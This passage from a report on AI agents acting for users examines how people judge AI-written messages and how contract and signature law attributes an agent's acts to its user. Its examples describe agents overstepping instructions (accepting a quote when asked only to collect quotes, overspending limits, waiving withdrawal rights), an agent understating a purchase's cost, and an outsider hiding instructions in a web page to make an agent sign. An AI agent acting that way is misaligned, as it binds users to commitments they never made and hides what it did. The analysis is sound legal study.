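| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label made John seem less warm, by about 0.9 standard deviations for thanks and 1.3 for an apology, which are large effects. The small increases in warmth for brags and blame were not statistically significant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes a message weaker evidence of character, whether good or bad, but their evidence is much stronger for good character. In their smaller experiment, with 119 people, the label again significantly weakened an apology, but its effect on a message of blame could have been due to chance. An AI label may therefore not soften an insult sent by a user's agent.

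Other studies find that people are judged most harshly for using AI to write personal messages. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. Participants saw people who used AI for love letters, apologies or wedding vows as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when those people admitted using AI, gave good reasons and finished the task themselves. Using AI for code or schedules drew far less criticism.

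*Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* reports some evidence to the contrary. In its experiment, each participant received one message from another player. Participants who knew the sender had written it with AI did not trust the sender significantly less than those who knew the sender had written it alone. This result was much clearer for the trust participants reported than for the study's objective measure, where the difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The result may differ from those of the other studies because the players were strangers, who had no obligation to send each other heartfelt messages.

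Readers may also find AI-written text less sincere because of how it reads. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) passed texts through chains of up to 100 language models, each rewriting the previous version. Readers rated how genuine an emotional post felt at 6.02 out of 7 before the rewriting and 4.74 after. This is an extreme case, since few posts are rewritten so many times.

In these experiments, people chose to send the messages and had AI help in writing them. An agent may send a message that its user has never read, and the message may not indicate this. A recipient who doesn't know will probably give the user full credit for a kind message and full blame for a cruel one. If the recipient later finds out, the penalty could be larger than in these experiments because the user did even less of the work, but none of the experiments tested this.

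Liu and colleagues point out that a clone's post stays on record and is visible to its owner's whole network. Even after deleting the post, the owner still has to correct the impression it made, and can do so only if they know something went wrong. All the owners interviewed said they would take responsibility for a clone's mistake and try to put it right, and most said they would contact the other person directly. But the friends said they would usually ignore a mistake unless it was serious and they were close to the owner. An owner may therefore never hear from the acquaintances who are most likely to be misled.

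These answers are predictions about imagined situations. People may find it easier to promise an apology in an interview than to make one. All the participants were under 35. The friends also knew they were talking to a clone, so they could discount what it said, which the recipient of an ordinary email cannot do.

The excuse "my agent did it" is hard to check. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) describes Liv, an agent that Borges built and added to WhatsApp and Signal groups with his friends. Liv had its own name, picture and phone number, but the friends still could not tell whether Borges had asked for a particular message, had left a standing instruction, or had played no part in it. Borges and Gill note that an owner can therefore say "that was Liv, not me" whether or not it is true. The evidence comes from two months of use and interviews with 12 group members, all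 of whom knew Borges. Messages that an agent sends from its user's own account are even harder to attribute, because recipients see only the user's name.

Even if people accept that an agent acted, they may still blame the user. Experiments on blame have produced mixed results, apparently in part because they differ in who chose the harmful step. In one scenario from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI told a person to make money, and the person decided to do it by hacking banks. Participants gave the person an average blame rating of 93.76 and the AI 25.27. By the same reasoning, people should blame a user less if the user set an innocent goal and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that fits this, in which people judged an AI's moral violation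 more harshly without judging its users or programmers more harshly. But *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) finds that working with an AI can increase the responsibility people assign to the human.

Users disagree about who is responsible. The potential clone owners blamed themselves and the developers, but not the clone. By contrast, *Rewriting the Self* (2026) cites earlier research in which users of AI writing tools felt less accountable when communication failed and blamed the AI. This may be because people see a clone as part of how they present themselves and a writing tool as separate. People can also be inconsistent about their ownership of a single text. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) cites a study in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its authors.

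The excuse also makes the sender look less competent when people believe it. In the experiment with John's messages, the AI label lowered his competence rating from 4.70 to 4.09 across all four types of message. Someone who explains that an agent sent an insulting email may avoid seeming malicious, but they also reveal that they let software write to people in their name without checking the message.

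## When the law holds a person to what their software did

Suppose Ana asks her AI agent to collect three quotes for painting her kitchen. The agent emails three painters from her account. One offers to do the job for $2,400, and the agent replies under her name, "That works for me, please go ahead." The painter buys the paint and turns down another customer. Ana has not chosen a painter, so the agent has overreached, but the painter has an email from her address accepting his price.

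Whether Ana owes him anything depends on attribution, the legal finding that an act counts as a particular person's. If a human assistant had sent the email, a US court would apply agency law, the rules on when one person can legally bind another. Lawyers disagree about whether those rules apply to software, and the answer affects how far Ana's private instructions can protect her.

### Authority and ratification

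American courts often follow the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an association of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agent acts with actual authority if the agent reasonably believes at the time, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act.

A principal can't spell out everything, so actual authority includes implied authority. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an employer who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and says only that it must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to spend that much, because the employer stressed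 urgency and did not mention cost. A spending limit would change the answer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) has a similar example in which an assistant with a $100 limit spends $150 and has to pay the $50 difference.

By this test, if Ana had asked a human assistant for quotes, the assistant could describe the kitchen and send its measurements, because painters need them to set a price. The assistant could not accept a quote, because collecting quotes does not require accepting one. If Ana had instead said "find me a painter for under $3,000", a reasonable assistant might have thought she wanted one hired.

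Apparent authority protects the third party who deals with an agent. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024) explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief and apparent authority depends on the third party's, but in both cases that belief must come from something the principal said or did. An assistant therefore cannot create apparent authority by claiming to have it. But if Ana had told the painter that her assistant was running the renovation, he could hold her to the acceptance even though she had privately told the assistant only to collect quotes.

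Under the American Law Institute's definition, a principal ratifies an act by affirming it afterwards, and the act then takes effect "as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". The legal scholar Deborah DeMott adds in *Ratification* that the principal's assent takes effect from the time of the original act. If Ana reads the emails and asks the painter to come on Tuesday, she has probably ratified the acceptance, and the contract dates from the agent's email.

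Ana has to know what she is approving. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction, requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" by a principal with full knowledge of the relevant events, so Ana cannot ratify an email she has not noticed. An agent's inaccurate report could also prevent ratification. Operator understated the cost of Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, and a user who approved a purchase based on such a report would not have known the real price.

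Ratification also requires that someone acted as an agent or claimed to. The American Law Institute describes a Ninth Circuit case in which the court held that the defendants could not ratify an unlawful text-message advertisement because its sender had not been their agent. This requirement poses a problem for software like Ana's, which wrote as Ana and never claimed to be writing on her behalf.

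### Whether software can be an agent in law

The Restatement defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another person will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other person consents. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, concludes from this that a computer program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function".

DeMott, the Restatement's sole Reporter (chief drafter), reaches the same conclusion about current AI in a 2026 article, *When Agentic AI Met the Common Law of Agency*. Mik's review of the article, *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026), sets out its reasoning. A legal agent consents to the relationship, owes the principal loyalty, and can be liable for losses, which requires assets of its own. An AI agent has no legal capacity to do any of this, and becoming more sophisticated does not give it that capacity. DeMott therefore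 calls it "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not the legal agent of either.

Treating the agent as Ana's instrument could cost her $2,400, because an instrument has no authority and so cannot exceed it. A court can then skip the question of what she allowed and apply ordinary contract law, under which the test is how a reasonable person in the painter's position would have understood the message. That person would have understood that Ana accepted. Her instruction to collect quotes would not change this, just as a private doubt would not, because the painter did not know about it. By the same reasoning, Fowler would be bound by his egg order, because Instacart received it from his account and had no way of knowing that he had asked only for a search.

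The instrument theory does not by itself show how far a person's responsibility for an instrument extends. The message must still be Ana's in some sense, and if a thief had stolen her password and hired the painter, she would have a good argument that it was not. Her actual case falls between that and hiring the painter herself, since she started the agent and gave it her account, but for a different purpose.

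DeMott accepts that parts of agency law might still be useful, since apparent authority could supply "anchor points for liability" where someone presents a tool to outsiders as able to act for them. Mik disagrees on two grounds. First, if the software is a tool, its user is already responsible and the doctrine is unnecessary. Second, apparent authority protects a third party's belief about an agent, so the third party must think there are two parties on the other side. People dealing with a company's bot may see only the company. The second objection applies to Ana's painter, who thinks Ana wrote to him and so has no belief about an assistant's powers. If the agent had signed itself as Ana's AI assistant, the doctrine would fit better, but the painter would also have had a reason to ask whether the agent could accept.

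Treating AI systems as legal agents would also impose rules that users might not want. Agency law charges a principal with notice of facts that the agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties. If the agent had come across an old message in Ana's inbox warning that this painter was unlicensed, a court could treat Ana as having known it too. DeMott sees some benefit in this rule because it could simplify litigation over systems whose workings are hard to inspect. Mik is more cautious because the doctrine assumes that knowledge is held in a human mind, and what a neural network has stored is difficult to extract.

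Others want to use agency law more fully. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) treats agency law and the economic theory of principals and agents as a robust framework for the problems that AI agents raise. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that people have long hired others who failed to do what their employers expected, so the law already has a large body of doctrine that it could update for AI. Gervais and Nay's *The Phantom Agent* (2026) replies most directly to DeMott. It argues that the law can use agency rules to attribute an AI system's acts without granting the system personhood, consciousness or moral standing. If Gervais and Nay are right, software's failure to meet the Restatement's definition matters little, because lawmakers could borrow the rules about authority and leave out those about loyalty and consent.

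DeMott objects that borrowing selectively from agency law risks "unmooring legal terminology" from the doctrines that give it meaning. When a human assistant overspends without authority, agency law can excuse the principal partly because the injured party may have a claim against the assistant. Riedl and Desai point out that software faces no such liability. If a court borrowed only the limit on authority, Ana would owe nothing, and the painter would have nobody to sue for his paint and his lost job, except perhaps the company that built the agent.

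The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises an article by law professor Christina Lee, who calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep a lasting but hidden influence over agents that supposedly work for someone else. Existing agency law has no category for them, and Lee proposes adapting duties such as loyalty to account for their influence. Her proposal would suit cases like Ana's, since the developer probably had more say than Ana did over whether the agent paused before accepting an offer. The instrument theory, at least in its simplest form, puts the loss on the user even when the design is at fault.

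DeMott has the stronger argument under current law, because the definition does require two persons and courts cannot easily drop that requirement. Her argument is weaker on whether legislators should create something similar for software. Desai and Riedl doubt that applying agency law directly to software is the best approach. They instead read the doctrine as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, for instance through the interfaces that control what an agent can ask other software to do. An agent with no tool for sending free-form replies could have asked for quotes but could not have accepted one.

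### What the US statutes settle

American legislators dealt with automated contracts long before language models existed. Nearly every US state has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. UETA stops courts from rejecting a record, signature or contract merely because it is electronic, and it leaves most other questions to existing law.

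The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) covers only transactions, meaning dealings between two or more persons in business, commercial or governmental affairs, and only where the parties have agreed to deal electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, and an exchange of emails about a painting job would probably be enough. A resignation sent to an employer who handles such matters by email is probably covered too. A public post usually is not, so UETA offers little help in deciding whose statement it is.

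Section 2 defines an electronic agent as "a computer program or an electronic or other automated means used independently" to start an action or respond to a record, without review or action by an individual. That describes Ana's agent, as long as she did not review the email. The official comment limits the term to "a tool function," so an electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. The comment adds that whoever employs a tool is generally responsible for its results, because the tool has no will of its own. DeMott's position is close to that of the comment, which is now 27 years old.

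The drafters also saw that the comparison might not last. They assumed that a program could act only within its preset instructions, but thought it conceivable that developments in AI would produce programs able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically". If that happened, they wrote, courts could interpret the definition to recognise the new abilities. They did not say whether the user should then be more or less responsible.

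Section 9 attributes an electronic record or signature to a person if making it was "the act of the person". The comment explains that a person's acts include those of their human and electronic agents. For example, if a computer is programmed to send a purchase order when stock reaches a set level, the order counts as the owner's. But that computer did what its owner had set it to do. The comment has no example of an agent doing something its user had not asked for, as Ana's did.

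According to the comment, the section prevents anyone from attributing a record to a machine instead of to "the person operating or programing the machine". In 1999 the operator and the programmer were often the same business, or the programmer had written the system to the operator's order. Ana operates her agent, but an AI company trained the model and wrote the software around it, so the phrase now covers two parties with different interests. Ana is still the more natural choice, because the email was about her kitchen and came from her account, but the wording does not require choosing her.

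The section also allows any kind of proof, including evidence that a security procedure worked. For people who use AI agents, this may matter more than the definition. A record of Ana's login to her email service is good evidence that a message came from her account, but it looks the same whether she typed the message or her agent did. She can try to rebut it with the agent's logs, but they would show that her own software sent the email, which makes it attributable to her under the comment.

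Even if the email is attributed to Ana, its effect under Section 9 depends on the context and surrounding circumstances, including any agreement between the parties. If her first message had said that she would make the final choice by phone, she could accept that the later email was hers and still argue that it did not form a contract.

Section 14 also allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed. A separate paragraph covers a contract between an electronic agent and an individual, which is the painter's situation. Ana therefore cannot escape the contract merely by proving that no human on her side read the acceptance. The comment explains that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", which again treats programming and use as one party's acts, although different parties now do them.

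Section 14 of UETA provides only that a contract *may* be formed. The drafters' introduction goes further, stating that electronic agents "programmed and used by people will bind the user of the machine", whether or not a human reviewed the transaction. A court could use that sentence as a guide to the drafters' purpose, but it is not part of the enacted rule. The operative sections leave the terms of the contract and the law of mistake to other law, though UETA has its own provision on correcting certain errors, which could release some people from an electronic contract.

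The federal counterpart, the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act of 2000 (E-SIGN), prevents anyone from denying effect to a contract solely because an electronic agent took part in making it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". E-SIGN states this condition explicitly, where UETA leaves it to section 9, but has no rule for deciding when it is met. A painter who relied on E-SIGN would still have to show, under some other body of law, that the acceptance was Ana's. In practice, neither statute lets a person escape a contract just because a computer made it, but the person can still argue that their agent did something they never asked for.

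### The UN model law and unexpected actions

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting addresses that second defence. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in 2024, but it has legal force only in countries that enact it. Like UETA, it upholds contracts that automated systems make without human review, but it is more definite about attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure governs. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose.

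Under a separate article, the other party cannot rely on an action if, in light of all the circumstances, the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The user therefore cannot escape the contract just because the action surprised them.

In Ana's case, the first condition is arguable. People who follow news about AI agents know that the agents sometimes go further than their users asked, and as such stories spread, users will find it harder to call overreach unforeseeable. The second condition clearly fails. The painter could rely on the acceptance because it was at the price he had quoted and gave him no reason for suspicion.

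The result would change if the agent had explained in its first email that an AI system was collecting quotes and that only Ana could accept one. The table compares the theories with and without that warning.

| Theory | Painter assumes that Ana wrote the email | Painter knows that only Ana can accept |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | Does not bind Ana | Does not bind Ana |
| Apparent authority | Unclear, as he does not know about the agent | Does not bind Ana |
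| Ratification | Binds Ana if she later approves, knowing the facts | Binds Ana if she later approves, knowing the facts |
| Instrument of the user | Probably binds Ana | Probably does not bind Ana |
| UNCITRAL model law | Probably binds Ana | Painter cannot rely on it |

The theories disagree mainly when the painter doesn't know that the agent needs Ana's approval. If he has been warned, an acceptance without her approval should fail under all of them, including the instrument theory, because a reasonable painter would no longer read a later email as her decision. A user can therefore protect herself better by having her agent tell the people it writes to about its limits than by giving it stricter instructions that they will never see. But the warning has to reach the right person, and an agent that ignores an instruction to collect quotes might also leave out the warning.

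### Three decisions, only one of them about contract

*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, is the closest of the best-known court decisions to Ana's problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2 traded on it through a program that one of its directors had largely designed. In April 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems stopped the exchange from receiving outside market prices. B2C2's program used a fallback price when it detected too few other orders, so it offered ether at 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's software, which was closing out two other customers' positions, bought at almost exactly that price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin before any human noticed.

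Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. The exchange's terms described a filled order as irreversible, and the court held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing the trades. Quoine's main defence was mistake. It argued that the two customers would never have agreed to such a price and that B2C2 must have known this. But only the programs were involved at the moment of sale, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted.

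The majority considered what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades, because the programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output. They found that he had not set the fallback price to exploit another trader's mistake. One judge, Lord Mance, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have allowed the reversal.

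The decision supports the view that automated trades can bind people who knew nothing of them at the time. It gives less guidance on Ana's agent, because nobody in *Quoine* argued over whether a program had gone beyond a user's request, and both sides had chosen to trade on an automated exchange. The majority's method also depends on the program's predictability. Suppose the painter had mistakenly typed $240 instead of $2,400, and Ana's agent had accepted. Asking what the programmer knew would not help, because the engineers who built the agent had never heard of the painter, and Ana had not seen the quote. Lord Mance's approach would be easier to apply, because a court could ask what a reasonable homeowner would have thought of a $240 quote.

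In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its website chatbot. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, a claim for harm caused by careless false statements, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

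According to the tribunal, Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and, as Mik notes, treated the bot as part of the airline's website. This result applies the instrument theory in practice, although the tribunal did not need a theory of agency to reach it. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and this one concerned a company's bot on its own site, whose answers customers had good reason to trust. The tribunal did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract to sell a cheaper fare. The case is still a useful guide to liability for statements, which UETA mostly does not address. A person whose agent gives false information could face a similar claim from someone who relies on it, if the person owed them a duty of care.

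The third case, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, concerns who enters a website when an agent browses it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon from the user's account. Amazon sued under two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California law, and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4. On August 18, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt on September 10 and left the August 4 ruling in place.

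The judges examined how the assistant works. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's own computer and fetches Amazon's pages as any browser would. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next but never contact Amazon's servers directly. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as referring to a person. The assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", the court wrote in a passage quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). So the user is the one who accesses Amazon, with the tool's help.

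SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026) explains that the court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access, a result the judges thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. When a criminal statute is truly ambiguous, courts resolve the doubt against liability.

The ruling undercuts the standard that Pattison and colleagues had seen forming in this case, under which an agent would need permission from both the platform and the user. Amazon could not show that it was likely to win, at least under these two hacking laws. But the ruling is preliminary, and the lawsuit continues. The court limited its holding to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it and said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It left open whether Perplexity might be liable for the assistant's actions under other law,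 including tort. It did not decide whether a purchase the assistant makes against the user's wishes binds the user.

The court's phrase "a tool, not a person" matches DeMott's view and the UETA comment, and lawyers will probably quote it in contract disputes. But the court's point was narrower than the phrase suggests, because the judges were interpreting one word in a hacking statute and their conclusion depended partly on where the software ran. An agent whose browser runs on its developer's servers might lead to a different result, because then the developer's computers would contact Amazon's. In comments published with McCarthy's analysis, the law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to examine closely what each provider does, and warns that a provider that crosses a still undefined line could become the legally relevant actor.

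The ruling is a mixed result for users. If they are the ones who access the site, they must also follow its rules. The court added in a footnote that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service with users. A shopper whose agent violates those terms may therefore breach their contract with Amazon, even if the agent buys exactly what the shopper wanted.

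## Which signatures, contracts, resignations and public statements can be taken back

Even when a court treats an agent's act as its user's, the user may be able to cancel it, correct it, or show that nobody seriously meant it. A shopper in the EU can return most online purchases within two weeks without giving a reason, but a British employee usually needs the employer's consent to withdraw a resignation, even an hour later. Lawmakers and judges developed most of these rules assuming that a person was present when the commitment was made.

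### What formalities are for

The legal theorist Lon Fuller's 1941 article "Consideration and Form" gives the best-known account of why the law requires forms, such as a signature before witnesses or a wax seal. *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy* (Kennedy, 2000) summarises his view that a form provides good evidence of an agreement, makes people think carefully before they promise, and draws a clear line between promises that courts will enforce and those they won't. Lawyers call these the evidentiary, cautionary and channelling functions.

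In a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts*, Fuller noted that courts refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing in return partly because people often make such promises "impulsively and without proper deliberation". A ceremony meets this objection because the person has to stop and perform it. According to Kennedy, Fuller also asked how far the situation itself makes people cautious. No rule requires an employee to hesitate before resigning, for example, but finding the words for a resignation letter takes time, and many people change their minds before they finish.

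An agent can complete a legal formality without anyone stopping to consider the purchase. When it completes an online checkout, it may leave better evidence than a human shopper would, including a log of every click, and the click on "Place order" still marks the point of commitment. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* observes that an ordinary checkout combines several legal steps, from reviewing the product to accepting the terms, in one recognisable event. With an agent, it may be unclear whether the user accepted when they set up the agent or when it clicked. The user had no particular product or price to consider at setup and was not present for the click. The Regulatory Review finds the same problem in consumer protection statutes, which assume that a human buyer receives the disclosures and makes an informed judgement.

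Legal formalities have lost their cautionary effect before. Chest of Books' *Instruments Requiring Seal At Common Law* explains that a sealed promise once carried extra weight because sealing suggested deliberation. Legislators then allowed a printed or written scrawl to replace the wax. Adding one took no more thought than signing a name, though the person doing it was at least holding the document.

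*Bound* (Emens, 2025) studies formal written contracts that the parties never intend a court to enforce, such as no-suicide contracts. If an agent signed one for its user, the signature would accomplish nothing, because these contracts depend entirely on the signer's involvement.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains in its comment that clicking "I agree" at the end of an order can qualify, but that someone may use a private cryptographic key just to gain access, without intending to sign anything. A user whose agent clicked "I agree" on terms the user had never seen could therefore argue that nobody intended to sign.

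Toomey (2026) would go further. In *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, he sees no good reason for the law to enforce a language model's output when it is entirely disconnected from what a person intended. Hoffman (2026) replies that legislators have already answered this by attributing whatever the agent did to the person who deployed it. Hoffman's reply fits the current statutes better. The argument about signatures would also rarely free a user, because most everyday contracts are valid without a signature.

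### Documents that the US statutes leave out

UETA and its federal counterpart, E-SIGN, generally make electronic records as valid as paper ones, but both have exceptions. UETA excludes wills, codicils (amendments to wills) and trusts created by a will. It also excludes most of the Uniform Commercial Code, including the parts on cheques and bank transfers, and allows each state to add exceptions. Because UETA covers only dealings between two or more people, it does not apply to documents that someone makes alone, such as most health care powers of attorney.

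E-SIGN's list, which appears in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, is longer. Besides wills and most of the Commercial Code, it covers:

- adoption, divorce and other matters of family law
- court orders, notices and official court documents
- notices that a company is cutting off water, heat or power
- notices of default, foreclosure or eviction that concern a person's main home
- notices that end health insurance or life insurance benefits
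- recalls of products that endanger health or safety
- documents that must travel with hazardous materials.

An agent might complete a will or a divorce too quickly, though both are grave decisions. The notices pose a different risk. A company or landlord sends them to an individual who needs to read them, and an agent that sorts that person's email could archive an eviction notice as clutter. A paper notice avoids that risk, although Congress made these exceptions long before such agents existed.

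An excluded document may still be valid in electronic form, but other law decides, because the statute's guarantee doesn't apply. Some states, for example, have passed separate laws that allow electronic wills. Many serious commitments, including resignations and ordinary contracts, are not on either statute's list of exclusions. UETA's drafters considered excluding real estate but found no sound reason to, so two people can agree on the sale of a house by email.

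Notarisation keeps a person involved. UETA lets a notary work electronically, but its comment describes the notary and the buyer in the same room while the notary checks the buyer's identity. Most states now allow notarisation by video. Either way, an agent with access only to its user's accounts should not be able to complete it alone.

### Signatures under the signatory's sole control

The EU's eIDAS regulation (European Union, 2014) recognises three levels of electronic signature, based on how reliably they connect a document to a person. It defines a signatory as a natural person who creates an electronic signature, so software can't be one.

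| Level | What it requires | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Electronic data that the signatory uses to sign, such as a typed name | A court may not reject it merely because it is electronic |
| Advanced | A unique link to the signatory, a way to identify them, signing data under their sole control, and a way to detect later changes | The same, but it is usually stronger evidence |
| Qualified | An advanced signature made with a certified device and a certificate from an approved provider | Equal to a handwritten signature |

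For an advanced electronic signature, the signatory must be able to use the signing data, usually a cryptographic key, under their sole control "with a high level of confidence", according to Adobe's *Electronic Signature Laws & Regulations*. Public bodies can require an advanced signature for their online services. The European Commission issued new rules in 2026 on the signatures these bodies must recognise.

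Suppose Ana, whose agent hired a painter when she had only asked for quotes, also lets the agent use her signing key whenever a task seems to need a signature. One could argue that she still has sole control of the key because no other person can use it and the agent is only her tool. She doesn't need to hold the key herself, since eIDAS allows approved providers to store keys for their customers.

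But those providers typically make the customer approve each signature, for example with a code on a phone. Ana's agent could sign a document she has never seen without her approval, and an outsider might trick it into signing something else by hiding instructions in a web page. That makes it hard to say with a high level of confidence that she alone controls the key. The wording does not settle the matter, but the better reading is that an agent free to sign on its own fails the condition, while one that prepares a document and waits for Ana to approve the signature on her phone can meet it.

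Ana might still be bound even if the condition isn't met. Her signature could still count as a simple signature, which a court may accept, and many contracts would bind her without a signature. The failure would matter most for documents that legally require a higher level of signature, or in a dispute over who signed.

Early English law was stricter with people who let others use their seals. Chest of Books' *Effect Of Seal At Early Common Law* reports that a seal bound its owner even if an agent or bailiff had affixed it without authority, because the owner "should have provided a better custodian". According to the medieval treatise Britton, someone who had lost a seal could avoid later liability by announcing the loss publicly. Ana could similarly revoke the certificate for her key, which would protect her from future signatures but would not cancel those the agent had already made.

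### Whose mistakes UETA excuses

A user who wants to escape a contract can try to show that it resulted from a mistake. Section 10 of UETA lets an individual avoid an order if they made an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shop's ordering system, and the system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. They must also report the error promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from it.

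For example, a shopper might type 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that accepts the order immediately. A shop can avoid the risk by adding a confirmation screen, but it can't remove the shopper's right through its terms of service.

This rule applies only when an individual makes an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent. UETA's comment explicitly treats an error by an electronic agent as a system error outside the rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that the rule also lets people avoid purchases made by their own shopping agents if they had no chance to correct an error, but that reading does not fit the text well.

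Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) describes a user who asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and an agent that orders 101 two-packs. The generous rule doesn't apply, because the user made no error and the agent was working for the user. The shop may even have shown a confirmation screen, which the agent clicked through. The rule could help a person who mistyped a quantity while using the shop's own AI assistant, because they would be dealing with the seller's electronic agent.

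Section 10 also covers a buyer and seller who have agreed on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one of them follows it, and the other would have caught the error by following it too, the one who followed it can avoid the faulty record. This helps the user if the shop skipped the procedure, but if the user's agent skipped it, the shop would have the right to cancel.

Otherwise, the ordinary law of mistake applies. American courts may release a party from a contract if only that party was mistaken, it did not bear the risk of the mistake, and either the other side had reason to know of it or enforcement would be unconscionable. An order for 202 boxes of dog food from a household account might well alert the seller. In another of Proskauer's examples, a user sets a limit of $100 for running shoes and the tool pays £250. That order would look normal to the shop, although the agent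 broke a clear instruction. Geoffrey Fowler's $31 egg order looked ordinary too. A court might also decide that anyone who gives an agent a payment card accepts some risk of error.

A user who remains bound could try to recover the loss from the agent's developer. Proskauer notes that the terms of service for early agent devices disclaimed responsibility for what the devices did and required users to cover claims arising from their use. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms, for instance if they are unconscionable or too well hidden.

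### Cooling-off periods

Under the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who buys from a business online can usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. The period normally starts on delivery for goods and when the contract is made for services. The seller has to refund the price and the standard delivery charge, but the buyer may have to pay for the return. Consumers can therefore undo many unwanted purchases by agents without explaining who placed the order.

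The exceptions cover several things that people are likely to ask an agent to buy.

| Purchase | Can the consumer withdraw? |
|---|---|
| Running shoes | Yes, within 14 days of delivery |
| A carton of eggs | Probably not, because the right excludes goods that spoil quickly |
| A shirt made to the buyer's measurements | No, because the seller can't easily resell it |
| A hotel room or restaurant table for a set date | Generally no |
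| A film download | Not after it starts, if the buyer agreed to lose the right |

An agent buying a film download can give up the right to withdraw without its user knowing. To start the download immediately, the seller must obtain the buyer's express consent and an acknowledgement that this ends the right. Lawmakers required both so that buyers would notice what they were losing. An agent trying to complete the purchase may tick both boxes, so that the right is gone before the user learns of the order.

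Since June 19, 2026, businesses in the EU that sell through a website or app have had to provide an online withdrawal function wherever the right of withdrawal applies. It must remain available throughout the withdrawal period under a clear label, such as "withdraw from contract here". The customer identifies the contract, then confirms the withdrawal with a second button. The business sends an acknowledgement with the date and time.

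This makes it easier for a user or their agent to reverse a purchase. But withdrawing is also binding. An agent told to "cut down my spending" might withdraw from a contract the user wanted to keep, and the seller would not have to offer the same price again.

US law gives buyers no general right to return online purchases. The Federal Trade Commission's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days to cancel, but it mainly covers sales in people's homes and at temporary locations such as hotel rooms and fairgrounds, and it excludes sales made entirely online. For most online orders, an American whose agent bought the wrong thing depends on the shop's returns policy. Federal law also gives borrowers three business days to cancel certain loans secured on their homes.

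### Resignations and whether they were "really intended"

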